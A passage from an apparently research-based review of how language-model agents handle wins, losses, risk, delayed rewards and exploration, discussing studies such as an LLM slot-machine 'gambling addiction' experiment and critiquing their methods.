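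If a learner with these rates starts with an estimate of 25 cents, a win raises it to about 47 cents and a loss on the next visit lowers it only to about 42. Given the coin flip for 40 cents or nothing, the same learner would value it at about 36 cents on average, and would strongly prefer it to a sure 20 cents. People showed a weaker form of the same asymmetry in an earlier study.

In a second task, the model also saw what the machine it had not chosen would have paid. The model learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. It therefore gave more weight to results from either machine that suggested it had chosen correctly.

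The asymmetry disappeared when the model did not make the choice. In the third task, half of the results in some blocks came from visits that the prompt attributed to another player. A single learning rate best described how the model learned from these results, while the rates for its own visits were 0.35 and 0.08. The prompt also said that the other player's results did not count towards the model's total, so who made the choice may not be the only reason for the difference.

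Unequal learning isn't necessarily a mistake. Schubert and colleagues trained small neural networks to earn as much as possible in the same kinds of task, and the networks showed the same asymmetry yet outperformed both Claude and people. The fitted rates may also exaggerate Claude's asymmetry, because the equations had no term for a tendency to repeat the previous choice. A model that repeats its choice after losses will look as if it learns little from them.

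### Staying put when the odds change

The best response to a loss depends on the task. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes a task in which one option was always rewarded and the other never was, until the two swapped. A single missing reward meant they had swapped, so the best strategy was to switch immediately. People did so after 96% of missing rewards, and macaques after 71%.

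When the odds are fixed but uncertain, a loss is often bad luck. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose repeatedly between two planets, one of which gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. At the least random output setting, the models switched planets after only 1% to 10% of losses. This did little harm, because they picked the better planet at least 95% of the time. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, so that neither was better, the models still chose one planet for 80% or more of their choices in at least 90% of runs.

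The same habit leads to worse results when the odds change. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 in a 250-round game of choosing between two planets, where each choice won or lost 100 coins. At first, one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%. Later, the odds were equal in some periods and reversed in others. The odds changed once the model had chosen a target planet, normally the better one, in seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 rounds if it had not. The models were told in the prompt that the better planet could change and would sometimes lose.

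The researchers ran each model 200 times with the odds changing in a fixed order and 200 times in a random order. The table gives the fixed-order result first. The human figures come from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough.

| Player | Lose-shift rate | Rounds before leaving the old planet | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% / 4% | 20 / 27 | 84 / 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% / 21% | 7 / 10 | 126 / 136 |
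| GPT-5.2 | 24% / 21% | 7 / 11 | 120 / 131 |
| People | 50% | 3 | 137 |

All three models repeated their choice after more than 93% of wins, but they switched after a loss less than half as often as people did. DeepSeek typically stayed with the old planet longer than any one set of odds lasted.

Wang and colleagues conclude that high total winnings can hide rigid behaviour. Gemini's results fit this conclusion, since it won about as often as people in the random order, but most of the totals are not high. Choosing planets by coin flip would win 125 of 250 rounds on average, and DeepSeek won fewer than that in both orders. The task's design partly explains these totals, because the odds change soon after a player finds the better planet but can stay the same for 16 rounds if the player keeps choosing the worse one.

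Switching after every loss would have been a reasonable strategy in this game. With win rates of 80% and 20% on the two planets, a player who always stays after a win and switches after a loss soon chooses the better planet 80% of the time.

The fitted learning rules suggest that DeepSeek and Gemini had low lose-shift rates for different reasons. DeepSeek's learning rate for losses was only about 0.03, so a loss hardly changed its estimates. Gemini's learning rates for gains and losses were both about 0.25, but its β was about 8, compared with 1.3 for people. If one planet's estimate is 0.5 higher than the other's on a scale from −1 to 1, a player with Gemini's β picks the higher one 98% of the time, and a player with the human β picks it 66% of the time.

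This account of Gemini depends on the choice of equations. When Wang and colleagues fitted a version in which each result also moves the estimate for the other planet in the opposite direction, Gemini's learning rate was more than twice as high for gains as for losses. They therefore use the fitted numbers to compare players, not as direct measurements of a psychological process.

These models reacted too little to a loss, while those Horowitz and Plonsky tested reacted strongly to the latest result. The feedback probably explains part of the difference. Horowitz and Plonsky showed the models the results of both options, so a loss often came with direct evidence that the other option was better. In the planet game, the models saw only the result of the option they chose. The models also differed. In an example from *Reflection-Bench* (2024), GPT-4o kept to a strategy of staying after wins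 and switching after losses, and missed the overall pattern of the task.

A low lose-shift rate in the planet game is different from loss chasing, because every choice put the same 100 coins at stake and a model that repeated its choice after a loss did not increase its bet.

### Stated odds and records of outcomes

People treat rare events differently when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, give the example of a choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The expected values are close, at −3 and −3.2. Most people who read the odds choose the sure loss, as if the rare loss were more likely than it is, while most who learn from experience choose the gamble, as if the rare loss were less likely than it is.

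Researchers call this the description–experience gap. In many of the experiments, people could draw from both options as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. The share of people choosing an option differed between description and experience by an average of about 19 percentage points when one option was safe and the other risky, and by 7 points when both were risky.

*Experience and rationality under risk* notes that small samples and recency are two common explanations for the gap. Someone who draws five times from the gamble above has a 59% chance of never seeing the loss. Rare events don't fully explain the gap, though, because *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) found one even when the risky option had two equally likely outcomes. People who learned from experience took more risks with gains than with losses, which is the reverse of the usual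 pattern when people are told the odds.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* tested 20 language models for a similar gap by giving them either the stated odds of two options or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each. The study used three pairs of gambles, presented each pair both as gains and as losses, and checked how closely the choices followed expected value. It also gave the gambles to 360 people.

The gap was large for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose choices followed expected value much less closely when they saw a list of payoffs. It was small for the reasoning models GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nearly all the open reasoning models had large gaps. People, by contrast, followed expected value more closely when they saw past payoffs, so the models were not simply copying a human bias.

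Part of any such gap can be reasonable, because a short list of payoffs contains less information than the odds. One pair offered a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96, which have expected values of 33 and 32.64. With 20 payoffs from each, the slightly worse option will have the higher average almost half the time. Many models followed expected value more closely with 100 payoffs than with 20.

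Like the ready-made human histories described earlier, these lists do not come from the model's own choices. The researchers used lists instead of live play because interaction would have added other influences on the models' choices. Those influences matter for a working agent, because its choices determine which results it sees. A model that interprets a list perfectly could still abandon a good option after two early losses and never learn that it was good. Claude v1.3 also learned differently when the prompt attributed the results to someone else.

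A paired experiment could separate these effects. One copy of a model would play a game. Before each choice, a second copy would receive the first copy's record, with a note that another player had made the earlier choices. Both copies would have the same information, so a consistent difference between their next choices would show that the model treats its own wins and losses differently from another player's.

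## Do agents chase losses?

In a simulated slot-machine game, language models from 2024 and 2025 often kept betting after losses until they had nothing left. Most of this behavior looks like a general tendency to keep playing rather than a reaction to losing. On average, the models raised their bets more often after wins than after losses, and some went bankrupt on their first bet, when they had no earlier losses to chase.

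### Loss chasing in people

Gambling researchers define loss chasing as either betting more after a loss or continuing to gamble after one. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, lists it among the signs of gambling disorder and describes a gambler who "often returns another day to get even". *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* criticises this wording for not specifying how much money or time is involved, and for leaving out chasing within a single session. Researchers are split on which kind to measure. In *Behavioural expressions of loss-chasing in gambling*, Banerjee, Chen and colleagues (2023) counted 39 studies of chasing between sessions and 38 of chasing within them.

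Within a session, a gambler can chase losses by playing on, betting more or playing faster. *Winning and losing in online gambling* (Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues, 2022) looked for all three in over 10 million rounds of an online dice game played by more than 2,500 people. After a win, players raised their stakes and were less likely to stop, which is called win chasing. The only sign of loss chasing was that they played faster after a loss.

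Casino data on return visits are also mixed. Zhang, Rights and colleagues (2024), in *Between-session chasing of losses and wins in an online eCasino*, studied 15,544 gamblers in British Columbia. Slot-machine players took about 9% longer to come back after losing one standard deviation more than usual, and came back about 7% sooner after winning one standard deviation more than usual. Roulette players were the exception, returning about 5% sooner after a larger loss.

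These averages can hide a minority with a serious problem, and some gamblers may want to return but have no money left. According to *Loss-Chasing, Alexithymia, and Impulsivity in a Gambling Task*, more than 75% of problem gamblers in one survey said they chased losses. In a laboratory game described in the same paper, anyone who kept playing was certain to lose everything, and 70 of 203 people played until they had nothing left.

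A player who keeps going until the money runs out is not necessarily chasing losses, though. In *Chasing among older-aged gamblers*, people who had been winning, losing or neither were equally likely to keep playing, and most similar experiments have had the same result. A test for loss chasing therefore has to compare what a player does after losses with what the same player does after wins.

Whether it makes sense to bet more after a loss also depends on the odds. When they are fixed and known, a loss doesn't make the next bet any better. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), which gave GPT-4.1 different personas, included a slot machine whose chance of winning started at 40% and rose by 5 points after each loss. After three losses the chance was 55% and a win paid double, so a larger bet made sense.

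### A slot machine that keeps 10% of each bet

The main study of loss chasing in language models is *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, by Seungpil Lee and colleagues at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology. Press reports are based on the first version, from 2025, which compared four commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The latest version, for NeurIPS 2026, adds two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

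The player starts with $100 and decides each round whether to bet or stop. A bet has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it returns 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of the stake on average. A player who wants to maximise expected money should therefore stop without betting. Before each decision, the model receives its balance and recent results, along with a note if it has lost several rounds in a row.

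In one condition every bet was $10, and in the other the model chose the amount. Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt by adding any combination of five lines: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint about a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games with each of the 32 possible prompts, or 1,600 games per condition.

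### Three indicators, and a flaw in one of them

The study measures three aspects of betting. Write r for the bet divided by the balance just before it.

- **Betting aggression** is the average of r over all rounds.
- **Loss chasing**, in the first version, is the number of losses followed by a larger bet, divided by the number of losses followed by any bet. The latest version instead measures how much r rises after a loss.
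- **Extreme betting** is the share of rounds in which r is at least 0.5.

The newer loss-chasing indicator is flawed because it counts an increase after every loss even if the player keeps betting the same amount. A player who bets $10 out of $100 has an r of 10%. If the bet loses, the balance falls to $90, and another $10 bet has an r of 10/90, or 11.1%. After a second loss, the same bet has an r of 12.5%. In Llama's games with fixed bets, r tended to rise as the game went on, although much less than when Llama chose its own bets.

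Comparing bets in dollars creates a different problem after wins. A player who always bets 10% of the balance bets $10 out of $100, then $12 after a win or $9 after a loss. The larger bet after a win looks like win chasing, even though the player risks the same share each time. After losses, comparing dollars is a stricter test than comparing shares, because a larger bet from a smaller balance is always a larger share of it.

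The first version of the study compared the four commercial models' dollar bets after wins and losses. On average, the models raised their bets 14.5% of the time after one win and 22% after five wins in a row, but only 7% to 10% of the time after losing streaks. They also kept playing slightly more often after winning streaks (81% to 89%) than after losing streaks (76% to 80%). Like the online gamblers, they chased wins more than losses, although some of the larger bets after wins may have been a steady share of a growing balance.

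The first version also combined the three indicators into an "irrationality index", which correlated with bankruptcy at 0.77 to 0.93, depending on the model. This is weak evidence of anything like addiction, because two of the three indicators measure how much of the balance is at stake, and players who stake more of their balance in a losing game go broke more often.

### Fixed bets and chosen bets

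All six models went bankrupt more often when they chose their own bets.

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets | $10 games with no bet at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10% |

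This comparison exaggerates the effect of choice, because $10 bets make bankruptcy very unlikely in a short game. A player with $100 has to lose at least ten of them, and the chance of losing the first ten in a row is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. The models' fixed-bet games lasted about two to nine rounds on average. When the models could choose their bets, a single bet of the whole $100 had a 70% chance of ending the game. Of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies with chosen bets, 320 came on the first bet. Those 320 games show a large appetite for risk, but they can't be evidence of loss chasing because the model hadn't yet lost a bet.

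The models also declined to play more often when bets were fixed, making no bet in about 16% of those games, compared with 7% of games where they chose the amount. Never betting is the best strategy here, so the absence of bankruptcies partly reflects good decisions not to play.

To address the difference in bet size, Lee and colleagues ran a further test on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini. They either fixed the bet at $10, $30, $50 or $70, or let the model choose any bet up to the same limit. With all five extra lines in the prompt, letting the model choose led to more bankruptcies in all 12 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. At $70, the bankruptcy rate rose from 0% with fixed bets to 40% with chosen bets for GPT-4o-mini, from 2% to 56% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 20% to 62% for Gemini. But with none of the extra lines, two of the three models never went bankrupt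 with either fixed or chosen bets.

This test is also harder to interpret when a model declines to play. GPT-4o-mini bet in only 36% of the games with a fixed $70 bet. Gemini's results are easier to interpret because it played every game at this limit. It averaged about $65 per bet and 2.9 rounds per game when the bet was fixed, and about $48 and 5.9 rounds when it chose the amount.

Longer play accounts for much of the difference. If we count only bankruptcies that happened by the time Gemini had staked $100 in total, the gap between the two conditions falls from 42 percentage points to 14. Each condition had only 50 games, so the remaining gap could be partly due to chance, but it had the same direction in all four comparisons of this kind.

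### Choosing again after a loss

To find out which part of the freedom to choose mattered, Lee and colleagues ran four conditions on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Who sets the bet | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game sets it at $70 | 2% | $68 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | $37 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 100% | 15.9 |
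| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 100% | 15.1 |

Letting Llama choose the bet once made little difference, but letting it choose again each round raised bankruptcies from 5% to 85%, even though its average bet fell. Lee and colleagues conclude that betting again after a loss, rather than making large bets, causes the bankruptcies.

This is good evidence that choosing again makes Llama keep playing, but weaker evidence that it chases losses. The results don't include how often Llama bet again after a win. If it bet in nearly every round whatever happened, it would still score 100% after losses and would usually go broke. The prompt format could also matter, since a small model shown a range of permitted bets every round may tend to answer with an amount.

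The models' written explanations provide some more direct evidence. A GPT model that bet its last $80 wrote that a win could "help recover some of the losses". In five of the six models, words about recovering losses were about 5 to 18 percentage points more common after a loss when the model could choose its bets.

These figures come from a keyword search that nobody checked against human judgement, and a model can mention recovering losses as a reason for caution. In one of the study's own examples of this language, GPT-4.1-mini acknowledges the temptation to bet more after three losses, then warns that doing so could use up its funds.

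### Targets and instructions

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of self-set targets more closely in a second game, in which the model could stop or choose one of three investments. The investments had a 10% chance of paying 9 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 50% chance of 1.8 times. All three lose 10% on average, so the model's choice among them shows whether it prefers more or less spread in the outcomes.

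Asking the models to set a target raised the bankruptcy rate by an average of 17 percentage points. The rate rose from 16% to 50% for GPT-4o-mini and from 21% to 42% for Claude, but barely changed for Gemma. The models also sometimes raised their targets as they played, which gave them further to go before they would stop. For example, when Claude had $66 left, it wrote that it wanted to reach at least $100.

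But a target can cause bankruptcies without any loss chasing. Suppose a player starts with $100 and will stop only at $200 or zero. Since every bet loses money on average, the player's average final balance must be below $100, so the player goes broke more than half the time. With a target of $400, the player would go broke more than three-quarters of the time. A model that followed its instruction to pursue a target would therefore look reckless.

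In the slot-machine game, bankruptcies rose with the number of extra lines in the prompt. Across the four models in this analysis, when the model chose its own bets, 11.5% of games ended in bankruptcy with no extra lines and 59% with all five. Stating both the payout and the chance of winning lowered the bankruptcy rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points compared with other prompts that had the same number of extra lines.

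Stating the conclusion worked much better. In another test, the prompt said that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best. With bets of up to $70, this cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to zero for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for Llama. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the instruction. Gemini and Gemma therefore seem to have kept betting because they misjudged what to do in the game, rather than because of a persistent tendency to bet. This explanation fits Llama less well, because it still went bankrupt in almost half its games when the prompt said that stopping was best.

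### Inside the models

The study also built a steering direction for each of the two open models, Gemma and Llama, from the difference between the model's internal activity before large bets and before small ones. This direction was then added or removed during play. Removing it reduced Gemma's average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of its balance, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. A direction built from the features that best predicted risky betting had no clear effect on the bets.

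Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar result with the Columbia and Balloon tasks, where the directions that changed a model's choices were those built from its own choices. In Gemma, the direction had a slightly stronger effect after losses than after wins. This hints at something specific to losing, but the direction mainly controls how much the model bets, and any model that can vary its bets must have some internal process that sets their size.

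### Is "addiction" the right word?

The first version of the study concluded that AI systems had developed "human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level", which goes well beyond the evidence. Gambling disorder develops over time, and the DSM-5 criterion for chasing losses involves returning another day. In this experiment, every game starts with no record of earlier games, so a model cannot return or form a habit. "Persistent betting in a losing game" would be a more accurate description.

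The results also depend heavily on the set-up. Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 211 of 6,400 games (about 3%) in the first version, but in about 36% of games in the latest version, averaged over fixed and chosen bets. The basic prompt printed in the first version included the odds and a request for "rational and strategic" decisions, while the one in the latest version included neither. It is unclear whether this explains the difference, but such a large change makes it hard to treat either figure as a stable trait of the model.

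All six models are old, and the one with the most bankruptcies has only 8 billion parameters. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the slot-machine experiment on current frontier models.

The best indirect evidence suggests that newer models would lose less. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) recorded how often models chose a gamble that was worth less on average than a sure alternative. GPT-4o-mini, which was also in the slot-machine study, did so 54% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 3% for GPT-5.2. A model that reliably turns down such gambles should stop early in a game where every bet is worth less on average than stopping.

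Even so, a model that handles one gamble well might do worse after a series of losses. In the same study's "memory" condition, Kimi K2.5 took 26% of the bad gambles, up from 10%, and 74% of the good ones, down from 94%. Its choices therefore became less accurate rather than simply riskier.

The slot machine may also be too easy for newer models, since a model that calculates the expected value once can stop before it has lost anything. A game with favourable bets would be a better test, because the agent would have reason to keep playing and the researcher could see how its bets change after losses.

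### Paper losses and settled losses

Whether people take more risk after a loss depends partly on whether they regard the loss as final. An investor whose shares have fallen has a paper loss, which becomes a realized loss when they sell. In experiments, Alex Imas (2016) found that people took more risk after paper losses and less after realized ones, a pattern known as the realization effect. A loss in these experiments was realized when money changed hands.

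Prospect theory offers an explanation. Suppose someone with the typical human values given earlier, an exponent of 0.88 and a loss aversion of 2.25, is down $10 and can flip a coin to win $10 or lose another $10.

If the loss is still on paper, the person counts it together with the new bet. Refusing means staying at −$10, which has a subjective value of −2.25 × 10^0.88, or −17.1. Accepting the coin flip means ending at either zero or −$20, with an average subjective value of 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 20^0.88, or −15.7. The coin flip has the higher value because it offers a chance to break even.

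If the loss is settled, the person starts again from zero. Refusing the same bet has a value of zero, while accepting it has a value of 0.5 × 10^0.88 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 10^0.88, or −4.7, so the person now refuses.

The difference between realized and unrealized losses could explain some of the conflicting results about people. Chen and colleagues point out that a loss in an online game may feel realized, because money leaves the player's account, or unrealized, because the balance feels like play money.

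Walsh and Barkett tested language models for the effect in *Representation Without Control* (May 2026). They described a gain or loss, said whether it was settled or still on paper, and asked the model for its next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a risk level from 1 to 5. They collected more than 54,000 replies from several models.

The models responded to the wording, but not as people do. Their wagers rose after large paper losses and fell after small ones. They also wagered more after larger realized losses than after a small one, whereas people become more cautious after realizing a loss. If working agents behave the same way, closing a losing position would not reliably make them more careful.

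That conclusion is tentative, because no model in the study played a round or lost anything. Each prompt described a past result and asked for one decision. Walsh and Barkett compared paper losses with breaking even on paper, and realized losses with a small realized loss. These comparisons show how wagers change as each kind of loss grows, but they don't directly compare a paper loss with a realized loss of the same size.

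The researchers then found a direction in Gemma 3 4B's internal activity that separated paper outcomes from realized ones, even in new prompts. Steering the model either way along this direction did not reliably change its wagers, and the median change was zero both ways. Gemma could evidently represent whether a loss was settled without using that information to decide how much to bet.

### Funding a failing project

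An agent can also respond to a loss by putting more resources into the project that caused it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and people do it most when they made the original choice themselves. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, in 6,500 trials.

In the basic test, the model played a finance executive who put $10 million into one of two divisions of a company. It then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first investment, the model advised an executive, two copies of the model discussed the decision, or the model played a character with a personal stake in the failing division. The table shows what happened when the division that received the first investment did badly.

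| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Model made the first investment | Gave the failing division 23% of the new money |
| Predecessor made the first investment | Gave it 26% |
| Model advised an executive who wanted to reinvest | Supported the plan in 0 of 500 trials |
| Two agents discussed it, with one in charge | Escalated in 46% of trials |
| Two agents discussed it as equals | Escalated in 99% of trials |
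| Model played an executive with a personal stake | Gave the failing division 69% of the money |

When o4-mini decided alone from the figures, it moved money away from the failing division. It invested slightly less there when it was responsible for the first choice, whereas people tend to invest more.

When giving advice, the model avoided backing a bad reinvestment, but it supported moving money out of a failing division in only 13% of trials and out of a recovering one in 86%. This pattern doesn't suggest sound judgement about where the money should go.

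The 99% escalation rate for two equal agents should not be relied on until someone repeats the experiment, because the reported numbers are inconsistent. The average share of money going to one division is 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, the same figures as the escalation rates. The two groups are almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487. If discussion between equals did make escalation almost certain, it would be alarming, since developers often have several agents check one another's work.

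The last condition is also hard to interpret. The prompt described an executive who had championed the failing division for over 20 years, held stock options tied to it, feared for their job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model made a single decision in this role, and it may have backed the division because the executive had supported it before, because the executive stood to gain from the options, or because it was acting out a story about someone who couldn't give up on the division. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split of the money rather than with the same decision without these pressures, so the experiment can't show which pressures mattered.

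## Are agents impulsive?

Language model agents often settle on an option or an answer too early, but there is little evidence that they are impulsive in general. Psychologists call people impulsive when they take a smaller reward sooner, act before they have enough information, or fail to hold back a response. The first two behaviors have clear counterparts in agents, but the third has only a weak one.

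| Habit in people | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|
| Taking a smaller reward sooner | Accepting a quick partial result when more steps would give a better one |
| Acting on too little information | Answering, buying or committing to an option before checking the facts that matter |
| Failing to hold back a response | Running a command it was told not to run, though without a physical urge to resist |

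### What waiting costs an agent

Waiting uses up an agent's steps, tokens or budget rather than causing it discomfort, so stopping early is sometimes the right decision. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives a general rule that an agent should wait while the reward grows faster than delay reduces its value, and act when the two rates are equal.

Suppose a coding agent's work improves by the same amount at every step, but each step carries about a 5% risk that the session ends and the work is lost. The expected value after τ steps is proportional to τ × e^(−0.05τ), which is highest at τ = 1/0.05, or 20 steps. If the risk is 10%, the best stopping point is step 10.

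An agent that stops at step 10 may be impatient, may expect the session to end soon, or may think that more work would add little. Tannira and Bettencourt show that an observer can't tell slower growth in the reward from steeper discounting of the future. A researcher has to know what the agent expects from waiting before calling it impatient.

### Holding back a response

In a go/no-go test, a person must respond to most signals but do nothing when a particular one appears. *CogBattery* (2026) ran a text version on language models. People responded to 21% of the no-go signals, while none of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters responded to any. This is weak evidence of self-control, because the text version has no time pressure and no key to press.

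Models do worse when part of the input suggests a wrong answer. In the Stroop test, the player names the colour a word is printed in, which may differ from the colour the word spells. The models' accuracy fell from 93% when the two matched to 56% when they conflicted, while people's fell only from 98% to 93%. In the flanker test, the player responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores its neighbours. The models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) were right only about 40% to 60% of the time when the neighbours called for a different response.

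These errors look more like distraction than a lack of restraint. In the Stroop test, the larger models answered with the misleading word much less often than the smaller ones did. Neither test includes an action that an agent could take too soon.

### Money now or money later

Psychologists measure impatience with choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. People value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which is called delay discounting. A common formula is the hyperbolic curve:

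V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount, D is the delay, V is what the delayed amount is worth now, and a larger k means more impatience. Suppose a person can have $60 today or $100 in 60 days. If k is 0.013 per day, the $100 is worth 100 / (1 + 0.013 × 60), or about $56, so the person takes the $60. If k is 0.004, it is worth about $81, so the person waits.

With this curve, a person's preference can also reverse. If both payments are delayed by another year, the person with a k of 0.013 values the $60 at about $10 and the $100 at about $15, and now prefers to wait. With exponential discounting, where value falls by the same percentage every day, the preference would never reverse.

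In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a 27-item questionnaire about delayed rewards. The models discounted three to eight times less than people, with discount rates (k) below 0.005 compared with about 0.013. But reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter one more patient, so the result depends on how the model answers.

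An earlier study, *LLM economicus?* (2024), found instead that every model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. The models were older, and the delays ran up to 50 years. Training can also make a large difference. In the CogBench experiments, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B was short-sighted but its chat version was far-sighted.

The broadest recent comparison is *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), which asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 11.3%. Newer models generally chose more consistently, and changing the user's name made almost no difference.

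At those rates, $100 in a year is worth roughly $90 to $96 now. With a k of 0.013, it would be worth about $17, although the delay questionnaire uses shorter waits. The models seem to have treated the choice as a finance question and applied roughly a market interest rate. Their answers are sensible advice for a user, but they do not show how long an agent will work for a better result.

### Choices that fit no discounting curve

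Some models' choices cannot be described as discounting. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied both the delay and the extra money for waiting. Qwen3-4B needed less extra money to accept a longer delay, which is the reverse of discounting, so a fitted k would be meaningless. The larger Qwen3-8B needed more for longer delays, as people do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) also found more regular behaviour in larger models. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and the curve fitted better as models became more capable.

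Instructions do not always make models more patient. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then gave them a list of choices between small sums of money at different dates. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted their choices strongly in the instructed direction. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more when told to favour it.

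The answer format may have caused some of these errors, because a model had to reply with only the number of the row where it would switch to the later payment. It could understand the instruction and still give the wrong number. GPT-4o's answers to the same question also varied widely, while Grok-3 gave the same answer every time.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran a simpler test that had a correct answer. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because it favoured options based on their position in the prompt. Of 30 models, only frontier ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models were right in 95% to 100% of cases. When a weaker model chooses the later sum, it may therefore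 be ignoring the dates rather than showing patience.

### Rising and falling bets in the Cambridge task

The Cambridge task, in which a player bets points on the colour of a box, can separate impatience from a taste for risk. Its five stakes, from 5% to 95%, appear in rising order in some rounds and falling order in others. An impatient player accepts an early offer, and so bets little when the stakes rise and a lot when they fall, while a patient player waits for the preferred stake in both orders.

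| Player | Bet when stakes rise | Bet when stakes fall | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the second offer | 25% | 75% | 50% | 50 points |
| Waits for a 50% stake | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Both players have the same average bet, so they get the same score for risk-taking. The difference in their bets between the two orders shows which player is impatient. If researchers used only falling stakes, the player who always accepts the second offer would look like a bold gambler.

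No one appears to have published a version of the task for language models that offers the stakes in both orders. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, the models saw all five stakes at once, so they did not have to wait for a larger or smaller one.

A version for agents would need to penalize waiting, for instance by deducting a step from a limited budget for each new offer. It would also need a check for position bias, because a model that tends to pick the first item in any list would bet low when the stakes rise and high when they fall, just as an impatient player would. To correct for this bias, researchers could show the complete list in both orders, with no waiting, and subtract any difference in the bets.

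### Settling too early in bandit problems

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The player must divide its choices between exploring (trying options to learn their payoffs) and exploiting (choosing the best option found so far).

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) found that models in 100-round games often stopped choosing the best option after the first few rounds and never returned to it. Playing longer cannot fix this, because the model never gets the results that would correct its mistake.

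In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. The models had ten options and 50 rounds. With step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the options on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without it, all three tried about 25%. The models rarely tried anything new after round 10.

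The smallest model also often repeated whichever action appeared most often in its record, even if that action earned low rewards. Someone who looked only at the choices might mistake this copying for a preference.

The researchers then asked the 27-billion-parameter model to work through the upper confidence bound strategy, which gives extra credit to rarely tried options. The model identified the right option in 87% of its calculations. After a correct calculation, it chose that option only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it took the best of the options it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). Of the results on early commitment, this comes closest to the everyday meaning of "impulsive", because the model usually didn't choose the option it had correctly identified.

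Making the models try every option once at the start helped more than any other change. The largest model then did almost as well as the strategy, so its main problem was too little exploration rather than misuse of what it had learned. On other tasks, however, *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that models also became worse at exploiting known results as the tasks grew from small to moderate size.

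Settling early can also be a good choice. With 20 options and only 50 rounds, the two larger Gemma models missed less reward than the upper confidence bound strategy, which spent much of the game exploring. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the small number of rounds. In a short two-option task from CogBench, most of the main models scored better than people while hardly exploring.

### Newer models and misleading names

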